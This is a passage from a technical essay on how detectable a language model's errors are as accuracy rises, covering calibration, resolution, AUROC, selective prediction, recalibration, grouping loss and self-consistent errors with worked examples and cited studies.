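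Model 2 answers "yes" when its probability of "yes" is 0.9 and "no" when it is 0.1. It is right 90% of the time, but its confidence in its answer is 0.9 on every question, so nobody can use that confidence to tell which answers are more likely to be wrong.

Over 1,000 questions, Model 1 makes 325 errors, 225 of them among the 500 answers at 0.55. A reviewer who checks those 500 answers catches 69% of the errors. Model 2 makes 100 errors, and a reviewer who checks 500 of its answers catches about half. Model 2 still leaves fewer errors after review (about 50, against 100 for Model 1), but the reviewer is less likely to catch any particular error, even though Model 2 has strictly more knowledge.

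A short calculation shows where the extra information went. Let $p$ be a model's probability of "yes" and let $c$ be its confidence in its chosen answer, which is the larger of $p$ and $1-p$. Both are equally far from one half, so $(p-\tfrac12)^2 = (c-\tfrac12)^2$. For a calibrated model the average of $c$ is the accuracy $a$. Hence

$$\underbrace{E[(p-\tfrac12)^2]}_{\text{resolution about the true answer}} = (a-\tfrac12)^2 + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(c)}_{\text{resolution about its own correctness}}.$$

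For Model 1 this is 0.0463 = 0.0306 + 0.0156, up to rounding. For Model 2 it is 0.16 = 0.16 + 0. More information has to raise the left-hand side, but the whole increase can go into the accuracy term. Here the accuracy term rises by more than the left-hand side does, so the ranking term falls from 0.0156 to 0.

Charpentier and Fernandes Machado illustrate grouping loss with the same two probabilities. In their example, an event has a chance of 0.9 or 0.1, equally often, and the forecaster always predicts 0.5. The forecaster is calibrated but loses 0.16 of possible resolution by ignoring what distinguishes the cases. Model 2 uses all of that resolution to choose its answers, so a reviewer who sees only its confidence has as little information as one who sees only the forecaster's 0.5.

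The objection holds up better under signal detection theory, the standard account of such judgements in psychology, which treats each decision as based on a noisy reading. Suppose the readings centre on +1 when "yes" is correct and on −1 when "no" is correct, with bell-shaped noise. The model answers "yes" to positive readings and "no" to negative ones, and its confidence increases with the reading's distance from zero.

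Most errors then come from readings near zero, where confidence is low. When the noise has a standard deviation of 2, the model is right 69% of the time and its confidence has an AUROC of 0.66. Halving the standard deviation to 1 raises accuracy to 84% and AUROC to 0.80. At two thirds, accuracy is 93% and AUROC is 0.90. In this setting, a more accurate model's errors are easier to rank.

Researchers who measure how well people can tell their right answers from their wrong ones treat the link to accuracy as a nuisance. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) derives from signal detection theory that this ability has an upper bound and depends heavily on skill at the task. *The future of metacognition research* warns that the AUROC of confidence changes with task performance, even though it doesn't depend on how confident someone is on average. A higher AUROC in a better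 model may therefore come from the model's skill at the task rather than from any improvement in how it uses its information to judge itself, though a reviewer benefits either way.

The disagreement comes down to what causes errors. When noise causes the wrong answer in a close call, more information makes the remaining errors of this kind easier to detect. But when the evidence strongly favors the wrong answer, as it does in one case out of ten for Model 2, confidence is high even though the model is wrong, so confidence does not help detect the error.

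People are often firmly misled. Koriat (2008) compared questions that most people answer correctly with questions that most people get wrong in the same way. People were more confident when they were right on the first group, but more confident when they were wrong on the second. Koriat proposes that confidence follows the popular answer, which comes to mind faster and which the same person chooses more consistently on different occasions. If so, confidence is a guide to correctness only while popular answers are mostly correct.

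Han and Dunning (2024), in *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts*, compared experts and non-experts in climate science, psychological statistics and investment. The experts were less overconfident overall and more confident when they were right. But they were at least as confident as the non-experts when they were wrong, and their resolution was about as low. According to the John Templeton Foundation's *The Overconfidence Game*, a short account by the study's funder, the experts were less overconfident because they got more answers right.

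Cacioli's experiment gives some evidence that a more accurate language model need not have more informative confidence. He asked four small open models questions from two trivia-style datasets and used the probabilities of their answer tokens as confidence. On the dataset TriviaQA, the least accurate model, at 48%, had the most informative confidence (0.30 on the log-score measure), and the most accurate, at 63%, had the least informative (0.15). The rank correlation between accuracy and the informativeness of confidence was −0.80 on TriviaQA and zero on the other dataset.

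Four models are a small sample, and a scoring error in earlier versions of the paper is another reason for caution. Those versions reported a perfect inverse relation between accuracy and informative confidence. Cacioli then found that the automatic scorer had marked correct answers wrong when they appeared inside longer sentences. It had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. The corrected results show no clear pattern, as one would expect if the theory allows movement in either direction.

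### Which errors disappear first

One reason to expect the remaining errors to be hard to find is that improving a model, or having it check its own work, removes only the errors that a person or system notices and can fix. This selection effect can increase the share of hard-to-find errors even if no individual error becomes more deceptive.

Suppose a model writes a program, tests it, and tries again until the tests pass. On each attempt, the program is correct 60% of the time, faulty in a way that fails the tests 30% of the time, and faulty in a way that passes them 10% of the time. Retrying raises accuracy from 60% to 60/70, or about 86%. The tests catch three out of four faulty programs on first attempts, but none of the faulty programs in the final output, because those have already passed.

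In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) showed that tests which sometimes pass faulty programs limit accuracy, no matter how much compute is used for repeated attempts. They also concluded that a weak model can't match a sufficiently strong model's single-attempt accuracy by retrying, so the selection effect is not a reason to keep using the weaker model.

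Usually the selection is less complete, because noticing an error doesn't always lead to a repair. Say a checker notices a share $d$ of the errors, and the model repairs a share $r$ of the ones noticed. A share $1 - dr$ of the errors survives. If the same checker looks again and reacts to each error as before, its catch rate on the survivors is

$$\frac{d(1-r)}{1-dr}.$$

If the model repairs any of the errors it is shown, the checker will notice a smaller share of the remaining errors than $d$, the share it noticed at first. For example, if the checker notices half of the errors at first, it will notice 34% of the remaining errors when the model repairs 49% of those it is shown, and 3% when the model repairs 97%.

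Both of these repair rates occur in practice. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) studied ten AI agents that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. The agents checked their own work more than 99% of the time, and about 93% of the errors their checks flagged were real. They still missed many mistakes, and they repaired only 49% of those they had correctly identified, with rates for individual agents ranging from 24% to 76%. Many of the remaining errors are therefore ones the agent had already found, and a reviewer could use a log of its checks to locate them quickly.

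Repair rates were much higher in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026), where a verifier compares a model's claims with reference data. The model corrected 80 to 97% of the mistakes the verifier flagged, helped by the verifier supplying the correct fact. Detecting mistakes was harder. For formation energies (the energy change when a compound forms from its elements), the verifier caught only 19% of the errors even after the researchers added a special detection step. The error rate fell from 31% to 24%, and the remaining errors were undetected ones, not failed repairs, so running the same verifier again would do very little.

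*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) describes the effect in a system meant to improve itself. A small model answers every question, and a stronger model, the verifier, accepts or rejects each answer. A stronger model also rewrites the rejected answers, and the developers train the small model on those rewrites. The training therefore covers only errors that the verifier caught. Wrong answers that it accepted never enter the training, and users receive them as if they were correct.

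Rajput and colleagues derive from this a rough floor for the error rate, equal to the initial error rate times the share of errors the verifier accepts. If a model initially gets 20% of its answers wrong and the verifier accepts 40% of those wrong answers, training should lower the error rate to about 8% and then stop lowering it. By that point the verifier would reject almost nothing, so anyone who measured quality by how often it accepts answers would think almost no errors remained.

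The floor has held up in a simulation, but Rajput and colleagues couldn't observe it in real models because the training made their small models worse. They did find that the verifier's verdicts can be misleading on grade-school mathematics problems, where its estimate of the error rate stayed near 3% from round to round while the true rate for the delivered answers ranged from 14% to 32%. They ran the training only once per setting, so little can be concluded from how the errors changed between rounds, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance in a single run.

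*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) directly tested whether stronger models repair a smaller share of their own errors, using 500 school mathematics problems and three models that are now old. The strongest, DeepSeek-Chat, solved 94% of the problems and repaired 17% of its errors when asked to check its work. GPT-3.5 solved 66% and repaired 27% of its errors. Li proposes an "error depth hypothesis", that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors. In support, Li reports that 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were slips in calculation, compared with 22% of DeepSeek-Chat's. Most of DeepSeek-Chat's errors came from misreading the problem or from faulty logic.

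The hypothesis fits the selection effect, but the experiment can't establish it. DeepSeek-Chat made only 30 errors and repaired 5 of them, so its true repair rate could be from about 6% to 35%, a range that includes GPT-3.5's rate. The models also classified their own errors, and a model that misunderstands its mistake may label it wrongly. The share of errors a model recognised did not consistently rise or fall with its strength. DeepSeek-Chat recognised 57% of its errors, GPT-3.5 recognised 82%, and Claude 3 Haiku, which was 70% accurate, recognised only 10%.

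The selection argument also assumes that the checker stays the same. A new model is usually better at judging answers as well as producing them, and better judging can more than offset the effect of selection. Such an improvement could explain Model C. If the checker does not improve, a catch rate measured on the old model's errors is likely to be too high for the new model's.

### When a model has nothing better to say

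A model can have good grounds to doubt an answer and still have no better one, so models don't generally repair every error they could notice. If they did, low confidence would disappear and every remaining error would look like a correct answer.

If a model gives the three options for a question probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, it picks the first. That answer has a 60% chance of being wrong, but switching to another option would raise the chance to 70%. More self-checking with the same information won't change the answer, so the model can't correct this kind of error itself. A reviewer can still flag it easily because the model's confidence is only 0.4.

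With only two options this can't happen. If "yes" has less than an even chance of being right, then "no" has more than an even chance and the model should say "no". To notice that an answer is probably wrong is to know the right one. Lichtenstein and colleagues state the rule for people who pick the likeliest option and then rate it: their confidence should be at least 0.5 with two options, and at least $1/k$ with $k$ options. (Model A's 300 answers at 0.45 are therefore possible only on questions with three or more options.)

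Open-ended questions leave the most room for detectable errors. A model asked for the winner of an obscure regional chess tournament might spread its probability thinly over a hundred names. Its best guess is then almost certainly wrong, and its low confidence can make the error easy to detect. The model could also avoid the error by declining to answer.

The minimum confidence also makes the ceiling on resolution tighter. A calibrated model that always picks its likeliest option has the most resolution when every answer is either certain or a pure guess. With $k$ options its resolution is then $(1-a)(a-1/k)$, so relative resolution can't exceed

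$$1 - \frac{1}{ka}.$$

In the best case, a model that is 90% accurate on yes/no questions gives 800 answers that are certain to be right and 200 that are coin flips in every 1,000. A reviewer who checks those 200 finds all 100 errors, and no yes/no model with the same accuracy can be easier to check. Yet the relative resolution is only 0.44. For questions with four options, the limit at the same accuracy is 0.72.

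On yes/no questions, this limit rises with accuracy, from 0 at 50% towards 0.5 near 100%. A more accurate model can therefore reach a higher relative resolution, even above 75% accuracy, where the maximum raw resolution falls as accuracy rises. Model 2 had a higher limit but no higher relative resolution. The limit also depends on the number of answer options, so a relative resolution of 0.4 would be close to perfect on a yes/no test but mediocre on an open-ended one.

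## Ranking answers by risk, and what recalibration cannot repair

The reviewer in the example with Models A, B and C opened the least confident answers first, so he used only the order of the confidence scores. If Model A had given its doubtful answers a confidence of 0.2 instead of 0.45, he would have opened the same 300 answers and found the same errors.

Order matters in the same way in selective prediction, where a system accepts an answer if its confidence reaches a threshold, and otherwise declines to answer or passes the question to a person. Coverage is the share of answers the system accepts, and selective accuracy is the share of accepted answers that are right. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if more confident answers are right more often, raises selective accuracy. Plotting selective accuracy against coverage for every threshold gives the accuracy–coverage curve. Some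 papers, such as *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024), instead plot the error rate among accepted answers, which gives the risk–coverage curve.

### The best possible curve

Suppose a model has accuracy $a$ and its confidence ranks every right answer above every wrong one. Then all accepted answers are right until coverage reaches $a$. After that only wrong answers are left to accept, so the best selective accuracy at coverage $c$ is

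$$\text{best}(c) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \le a, \\ a/c & \text{if } c > a. \end{cases}$$

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, call the distance between this curve and the real one the selective-classification gap. The gap is zero at full coverage, where both curves equal $a$.

Here are the figures for the three models from the reviewing example. Model B is the one that gives every answer the same confidence.

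| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at full coverage | 80% | 95% | 95% |
| Accuracy at 70% coverage | 95% | 95% | 99% |
| Area under the curve | 0.925 | 0.950 | 0.988 |
| Area of the gap | 0.054 | 0.049 | 0.011 |
| AUROC | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.88 |

Model B has a larger area under the curve than Model A, even though its confidence is uninformative. Its curve is flat at its accuracy, 0.95, so the area is also 0.95. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) points out that the area depends on both the base error rate and the quality of the ranking.

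The gap between the best curve and the real one still depends on accuracy. At accuracy $a$, the area under the best curve is $a - a\ln a$, so a model with no ranking ability has a gap of area $-a\ln a$. That is 0.18 at 80% accuracy, 0.049 at 95% and 0.010 at 99%, so the gap shrinks as accuracy rises even though the model's confidence remains useless. AUROC avoids this because it compares right answers with wrong ones regardless of how many there are of each, so uninformative confidence gets an AUROC of 0.5 at any accuracy.

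The measures can also disagree when accuracy is the same. Suppose two checkers rank the same ten answers from least to most risky, and two of the answers are wrong. One checker puts the errors in second and tenth place, and the other puts them in fifth and seventh. Both have an AUROC of 0.56, but their average selective accuracies over the ten coverage levels are 0.80 and 0.87. An error in second place lowers the accuracy at nearly every threshold, and lowers it most when the system accepts few answers.

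Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, proposed another measure, the average risk of an undetected failure. This is the share of all answers that are both wrong and accepted, averaged over coverage levels, and it works out as

$$(1-a)\left[a(1-\text{AUROC}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)\right].$$

It is 0.048 for Model A and 0.025 for Model B. Model B is the better choice for someone who wants few errors to slip through and doesn't yet know how many answers they can review. But AUROC is the better guide to whether a given error is likely to stand out.

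### Where the gap comes from

Rabanser and Papernot also bound the gap by a sum of terms, each with a different cause. For a given question, let $r$ be the true probability that the model's answer is right, and let $r^*$ be the probability for the best answer anyone could give from the same input. At a given coverage, let $K$ be the set of answers that the model's confidence accepts, and let $K^*$ be the equally large set with the highest values of $r$. Then

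$$\text{gap} \le \underbrace{E[1-r^* \mid K^*]}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{E[r^*-r \mid K^*]}_{\text{approximation}} + \underbrace{E[r \mid K^*] - E[r \mid K]}_{\text{ranking}}.$$

- **Noise** is the error that even the best possible model would make, because the input doesn't settle the answer.
- **Approximation** is the accuracy lost because the model falls short of the best possible one.
- **Ranking** is the accuracy lost by accepting the wrong answers. It is zero if the confidence puts the answers in order of $r$.

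The three terms add up to the error rate among accepted answers. This error rate equals the gap when coverage is at most $a$ and exceeds it at higher coverage.

These definitions differ slightly from the ones in the paper, which average noise and approximation over $K$ and measure approximation in another way. With the paper's definitions, the bound can fail. For example, a model might always answer "yes" to questions where "yes" has a 20% chance of being right. At 20% coverage its gap is 0.8, but the paper's terms add up to only 0.2. The idea of an error budget still holds with the corrected definitions.

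With a finite test set, Rabanser and Papernot add a term for sampling error, which shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of test questions. They add another for practical problems, such as incomplete training or a change in the kind of data the model receives.

Model 2 in the earlier yes/no example, which was 90% likely to be right on every question, shows why the terms are worth separating. If no information is available beyond what the model has, its gap of 0.1 is entirely noise, and reordering its answers would not help.

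Rabanser and Papernot first tested the budget on artificial data. They generated points in two interlocking crescents and used classifiers to predict which crescent each point came from. Making the crescents overlap increased the noise and lowered the curve. Replacing a small neural network with a straight-line classifier, which can't follow the crescents' shape, also widened the gap.

They found similar effects with photographs. The gap was wider for images that people had labelled inconsistently, for smaller networks, and for images that the researchers had blurred or otherwise corrupted. It also widened when a cancer detector received tissue images from a different hospital.

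For language, they compared two versions of Google's Gemma 3 on multiple-choice questions, using the probability of the answer token as confidence.

| Test | Model | Accuracy | Area of the gap | Share of the no-ranking gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4B | 56.2% | 0.114 | 35% |
| ARC-Challenge | 12B | 68.9% | 0.091 | 35% |
| MMLU | 4B | 59.6% | 0.107 | 35% |
| MMLU | 12B | 74.5% | 0.082 | 37% |

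Greater capacity does reduce the gap, as Rabanser and Papernot conclude. But the last column divides each gap by $-a\ln a$, the gap of an equally accurate model with no ranking ability, and this ratio hardly changes. The larger model got more questions right but, by this measure, ranked its answers no better. Two models are too few to establish a trend.

### What recalibration changes

Overconfident models are common, and the usual remedy is to recalibrate them. This means collecting questions with known answers, comparing the model's stated confidence with how often its answers are correct, and fitting a function that converts the first into the second. Temperature scaling, the most popular method, divides the model's raw scores for the possible answers by a number $T$ before turning them into probabilities. A $T$ above 1 pulls the probabilities closer together.

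Most recalibration functions preserve order, so an answer that had higher confidence than another never ends up with lower confidence. If the function also never maps two different confidences to the same value, the system accepts the same answers at each coverage level, so the accuracy–coverage curve, the gap and AUROC don't change. If the function is flat in places, it can give the same confidence to answers that used to differ, erasing the order between them.

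Temperature scaling can break this rule when a question has three or more options. In an example from Rabanser and Papernot, a model assigns probabilities of 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21 to the options for one question, and 0.51, 0.46 and 0.03 to those for another. With $T = 3$, the top probabilities become 0.41 and 0.43, so the two answers swap places in the ranking. This happens because rescaling leaves the first question with two likely alternatives to the top answer and the second with mainly one. Such swaps sometimes improve the ranking, but the effect is small in practice.

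Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, gives figures for a small network that sorts photographs into 100 categories:

| Method | Calibration error | Area of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | 0.142 | 0.086 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.008 | 0.085 |
| Average of five networks | 0.019 | 0.065 |

Temperature scaling removed almost all of the calibration error and almost none of the gap. Averaging five separately trained networks did narrow the gap, because their disagreements carry information that a single network's confidence lacks. (Averaging usually raises accuracy too, which would narrow the gap by itself.)

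Recalibration can also change a language model's confidence scores without reordering its answers. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), a test of language models as content moderators, fitting one temperature per model cut calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 and left the ranking unchanged. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which a model trained on correctness answered medical exam questions. The best temperature was about 48, which compressed stated confidences from the range 0.5 to 1 into the range 0.50 to 0.62 but kept the answers in the same order. Recalibration can even make calibration worse. In *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026), a study of image analysis, it raised calibration error from 0.035 to 0.043 while AUROC stayed at 0.722.

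Recalibration does matter when people set the threshold as a probability. If reviewing an answer costs a tenth as much as accepting a wrong one, people should accept only answers with a confidence of at least 0.9. This rule works only if answers with a confidence of 0.9 are right 90% of the time. The rule can also be brittle. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) applied it to a small model's answers to mathematics problems. Refitting the recalibration function lowered the model's highest confidence from 0.900015 to 0.899516, and the share of accepted answers fell from 73% to zero.

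### A hundred open conjectures

A model with terrible calibration can still rank its answers usefully. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, give an example from research mathematics. In August 2026 they asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, which studies curved spaces using calculus. The model had to pick problems that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, and state a probability for each. It then worked on them until September 1.

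The researchers excluded eight problems that already had solutions when the model made its forecasts and five whose statements turned out to be faulty. The model solved 9 of the remaining 87, and Lean checked the proofs.

| Stated probability | Problems | Mean stated | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 2 | 5% |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 1 | 5% |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 3 | 18% |
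| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 3 | 38% |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0 | 0% |

The mean stated probability was 0.617, which implies about 54 solutions. The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 from always saying 0.5. Splitting the score by the bands in the table gives a reliability of about 0.267, a resolution of 0.010 and an uncertainty of 0.093. Most of the penalty therefore comes from overconfidence, and recalibration could remove that part. Forecasts that matched the share solved in each band would have scored about 0.083.

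But the AUROC was 0.714. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave a probability of at least 0.75, and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician who could run the model on only a few problems would have done better to choose those with the highest probabilities than to choose at random.

The evidence for this ranking ability is thin. With nine successes, a rough 95% interval for AUROC runs from about 0.5 to 0.9. Several of the solved problems were also closely linked, with one argument settling two of them and another settling three. The forecasts of whether the model would find a solution were made before it tried, and a model may be better or worse at judging a proof it has already written. According to Khaitan and colleagues, the high forecasts often reflected mathematical structure the model could exploit, but the model also repeatedly mistook a plausible reduction of the problem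 for a full proof.

### Grouping loss

Recalibration can't separate answers that have the same confidence, even when something else about them shows which are wrong. Grouping loss measures how much of this information is lost.

As before, $Y$ is the outcome (1 if the answer is right), $S$ is the stated confidence and $C$ is the share of right answers at that confidence. Now let $Q$ be the probability that the answer is right given everything a checker can observe about it, such as the question, the wording of the answer and the confidence itself. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado derive a chain of losses, one for each step from less information to more. For the Brier score it is

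$$E[(S-Y)^2] = \underbrace{E[(S-C)^2]}_{\text{reliability}} + \underbrace{E[(C-Q)^2]}_{\text{grouping loss}} + \underbrace{E[Q(1-Q)]}_{\text{remaining uncertainty}}.$$

This follows from the three-part split. Uncertainty minus resolution equals $E[C(1-C)]$, and $C$ is the average of $Q$ over all answers with the same confidence. So $E[C(1-C)]$ is the sum of the variance of $Q$ within each confidence level, which is the grouping loss, and the uncertainty left once $Q$ is known. Grouping loss is therefore the extra resolution a checker could gain by using everything it can observe.

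A forecaster who always says 0.5 when the true chance is 0.9 or 0.1 has a Brier score of 0.25, made up of 0 for reliability, 0.16 for grouping loss and 0.09 for remaining uncertainty. Recalibration would not improve this score, because it can reduce only the reliability term, which is already 0. Reducing the grouping loss requires forecasts that use whatever distinguishes the 0.9 cases from the 0.1 cases.

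Dey and colleagues give an example that is closer to checking a language model. Every answer has a confidence of 0.8, and 80% of the answers are right. All the wrong ones confuse minutes with hours. A reviewer who sees only the confidence finds, on average, one error in every five answers he opens. If he can also read the questions and has noticed the pattern, he can go straight to the ones that involve converting time.

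Whether an error is detectable depends on what the checker can see. The same wrong answer may be hidden from someone who has only a confidence number, fairly suspicious to someone who knows which topics the model is bad at, and obvious to someone with a reference book. Model 2's errors were undetectable only to a reviewer with no information beyond its confidence. The remaining uncertainty also depends on the observer. If a checker can look up the true answer, $Q$ is always 0 or 1, so no uncertainty remains and the whole shortfall in resolution counts as grouping loss.

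Dey and colleagues measured part of this loss in four small language models. They trained predictors of correctness on each model's internal activity and its probabilities for all the options. They then compared these predictors with the best order-preserving function of the top probability that they could fit to the same predictions. On yes/no reading questions, using only the top probability worsened the Brier score by 0.012 to 0.017 for all four models. On science questions, the loss was clear for only one model.

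Estimating the full grouping loss is harder, because nobody can observe $Q$. Each answer is simply right or wrong. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond Calibration*, found a way to estimate a minimum for it:

1. Sort the answers into bins by confidence.
2. Within each bin, use half of the data to divide the answers into regions. A decision tree does this by looking for features of the network's internal activity that separate right answers from wrong ones.
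3. Use the other half to measure how often the answers in each region are right.
4. Calculate how much these frequencies vary within a bin.

Suppose the answers in the 0.7 confidence bin split into two equal regions, with 60% right in one and 80% in the other. The bin looks perfectly calibrated, but it contributes a grouping loss of at least 0.1², or 0.01. The true figure may be higher, since a finer division could reveal more differences. Two corrections keep the estimate from being too high. One subtracts the chance variation from small samples, and the other subtracts the variation from mixing slightly different confidence values in a bin.

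Perez-Lebel and colleagues applied this to 15 image classifiers. They found little or no grouping loss on ordinary photographs like those in the training data. On paintings, toys, origami and other renditions of the same objects, most of the networks had substantial grouping loss, even after recalibration. One recalibrated network was strongly overconfident on some kinds of image and underconfident on others, and these errors cancelled out on average. A language model that sorted questions by topic also had grouping loss on topics missing from its training data, but showed no sign of it on familiar ones. A calibration test on familiar material can therefore miss groups of errors that appear when people use the model for something new.

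## What happens to error signals as models grow

Larger and newer language models are often better calibrated, and some are also better at ranking their answers by how likely they are to be correct. But on short factual questions, models repeat a growing share of their remaining errors every time someone asks, and a model's own uncertainty is a poor way to detect these errors. On hard problems that need long reasoning, large models' errors vary more from one attempt to the next, so repeated attempts can expose more of them.

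### Early evidence, mostly about calibration

The worry that bigger networks are overconfident began with image classifiers. In 2017, Chuan Guo and co-authors found that modern classifiers were more accurate than older, smaller ones but much worse calibrated, meaning that their confidence matched their accuracy less closely. They did not measure ranking, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, so their result doesn't show whether the newer networks' errors had become harder to find.

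Matthias Minderer and co-authors repeated the calibration comparison in 2021 with newer designs. Some of the most recent and accurate networks were among the best calibrated, and the link between size and poor calibration was weaker than before. Lin and colleagues conclude from such results that the need for recalibration depends on the model and the dataset.

In 2023, Ido Galil, Mohammed Dabbah and Ran El-Yaniv measured both properties in 523 image classifiers. One classifier was 99% accurate on the 47% of images it accepted. A large competing network couldn't reach 99% however few images it accepted, because some of its most confident answers were wrong. Networks trained to imitate another network's outputs tended to have more useful confidence scores than the rest.

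For language models, the early results were encouraging. Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2022 that their larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. They also had models propose an answer and then estimate the probability that it was true. These estimates improved with size, both in calibration and in how well they separated right answers from wrong ones. (The models were mostly base models, and later training can change their calibration.)

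A year later, Harsha Nori and co-authors compared the calibration of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on questions from US medical licensing exams. When GPT-4 gave its answer a probability of about 96%, it was right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at a similar confidence. GPT-4 also answered far more questions correctly overall, which by itself narrows the gap between an overconfident model's confidence and its accuracy.

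Most of this early evidence that scale helps is therefore about calibration, which developers could often have improved by recalibrating the smaller model. There is less evidence about ranking.

### Errors that a model repeats

One way to rank answers is to ask the model the same question several times and distrust the answers that change. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied the errors this method misses.

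The researchers first recorded the answer a model gives when it always picks the most likely next token. They then sampled 15 more answers with some randomness, and treated two answers as the same if each implied the other. They called a wrong answer a *self-consistent error* if all 15 samples meant the same thing as the original, and an *inconsistent error* if any sample differed.

Tan and colleagues counted both kinds of error in nine models on TriviaQA and on SciQ, a set of science questions. Five models were from the Qwen2.5 family, with 3 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and four were from the Llama family, with 1 to 70 billion. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of the total.

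Next, the researchers tested how well different checkers find each kind of error, using four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They built one test set in which every wrong answer was a self-consistent error, and another in which every wrong answer was inconsistent. Both sets had equal numbers of wrong answers, and the same number of right ones. The checkers were:

- **Token probability:** the average log-probability of the tokens in the answer.
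- **Self-judgement:** the probability the model gives to "true" when someone asks it whether its answer is true.
- **Semantic entropy:** a measure of how widely ten sampled answers differ in meaning.
- **A probe:** trained on the model's activations.

The AUROCs below are averages over the four models and two datasets.

| Checker | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
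| Self-judgement | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe, trained on the other dataset | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Probe, trained on the same dataset | 0.91 | 0.81 |

Semantic entropy is the best of the checkers that need no training when errors are inconsistent, and worse than guessing when they are self-consistent. The reason is simple. If a model repeats an error every time, the entropy is zero, which is the lowest possible value. A right answer can then at best tie with the error, which counts as half. If the model also repeats 92% of its right answers every time, the AUROC is 0.92/2 = 0.46. (In individual tests it ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. It can exceed 0.5 because the checker may draw fresh samples that disagree.)

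The probes did better, so the activations must contain some information about correctness that the answers don't reveal. But self-consistent errors were also harder for the probes to detect, especially when the probes were trained on one dataset and tested on the other.

A model can become more accurate while its errors become harder to detect. Suppose a small model gets 500 of 1,000 questions wrong, with 400 inconsistent errors and 100 self-consistent ones. A larger model gets 200 wrong, with 100 errors of each kind, so the self-consistent share rises from 20% to 50%. If confidence on right answers is distributed the same way in both models, the AUROC over all errors is the average of the AUROCs for the two kinds, weighted by their shares.

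For semantic entropy, the small model's overall AUROC is 0.2 × 0.46 + 0.8 × 0.88 = 0.80, and the larger model's is 0.5 × 0.46 + 0.5 × 0.88 = 0.67. The larger model makes 300 fewer errors, and semantic entropy detects each kind of error equally well in both models, but a given error from the larger model is less likely to score higher than a correct answer. The AUROC of a probe trained on the same dataset would fall only from 0.89 to 0.86.

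There are two reasons to be careful with the trend itself. All nine models had been trained further to follow instructions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. The definition also depends on the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are. Tan and colleagues used 0.5, which favours answers that are already likely.

For example, suppose a model gives probabilities of 80% and 20% to the two possible one-token answers to a question. At a temperature of 0.5, it picks the likelier answer 94% of the time, and there is a 40% chance that all 15 samples agree on that answer. At a temperature of 1, that chance is 3.5%. Some self-consistent errors may therefore hide uncertainty that sampling at a higher temperature would reveal.

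### Reading a second model's activations

Different models tend to repeat different errors. Among the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors, only 9.6% led Llama-3.1-70B to make the same error consistently. Tan and colleagues used this to build a *cross-model probe*:

1. Give the question and the first model's answer to a second model, without asking it to write anything.
2. Train a probe on the second model's activations to predict whether the answer is right.
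3. Average its score with that of the probe on the first model, using the weights that work best on a separate set of questions.

On self-consistent errors, using the second model raised the average AUROC from 0.81 to 0.86 for probes trained on the same dataset, and from 0.75 to 0.83 for probes trained on the other dataset. This method needs one pass through the second model, whereas methods that compare sampled answers from two models need 10 to 20 extra answers per question.

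The choice of second model made a difference. For the answers of Qwen2.5-7B to the science questions, the original probe had an AUROC of 0.825:

| Second model | AUROC of the combined probes |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.836 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.845 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.869 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.879 |

Even a smaller second model helped, and at each size a model from another family helped more than one from the same family. But larger models brought larger gains. With Qwen2.5-72B, the best results came from giving no weight to the first model's activations, so a strong model was just assessing a weaker model's answer. The strongest model available has no stronger model to assess its answers, though a weaker one from another family might still help.

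### Errors that change between attempts

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked whether very capable AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They split a model's error into bias, which stays the same across attempts, and variance, which changes between attempts.

The split is easiest to see on a question with two possible answers. Let $e$ be the probability that the model gives the wrong one. If a wrong answer counts as 1 and a right answer as 0, the model's average answer is $e$. The squared distance from this average to the right answer is $e^2$, and the variance around the average is $e(1-e)$. So

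$$\underbrace{e}_{\text{error}} = \underbrace{e^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{e(1-e)}_{\text{variance}}.$$

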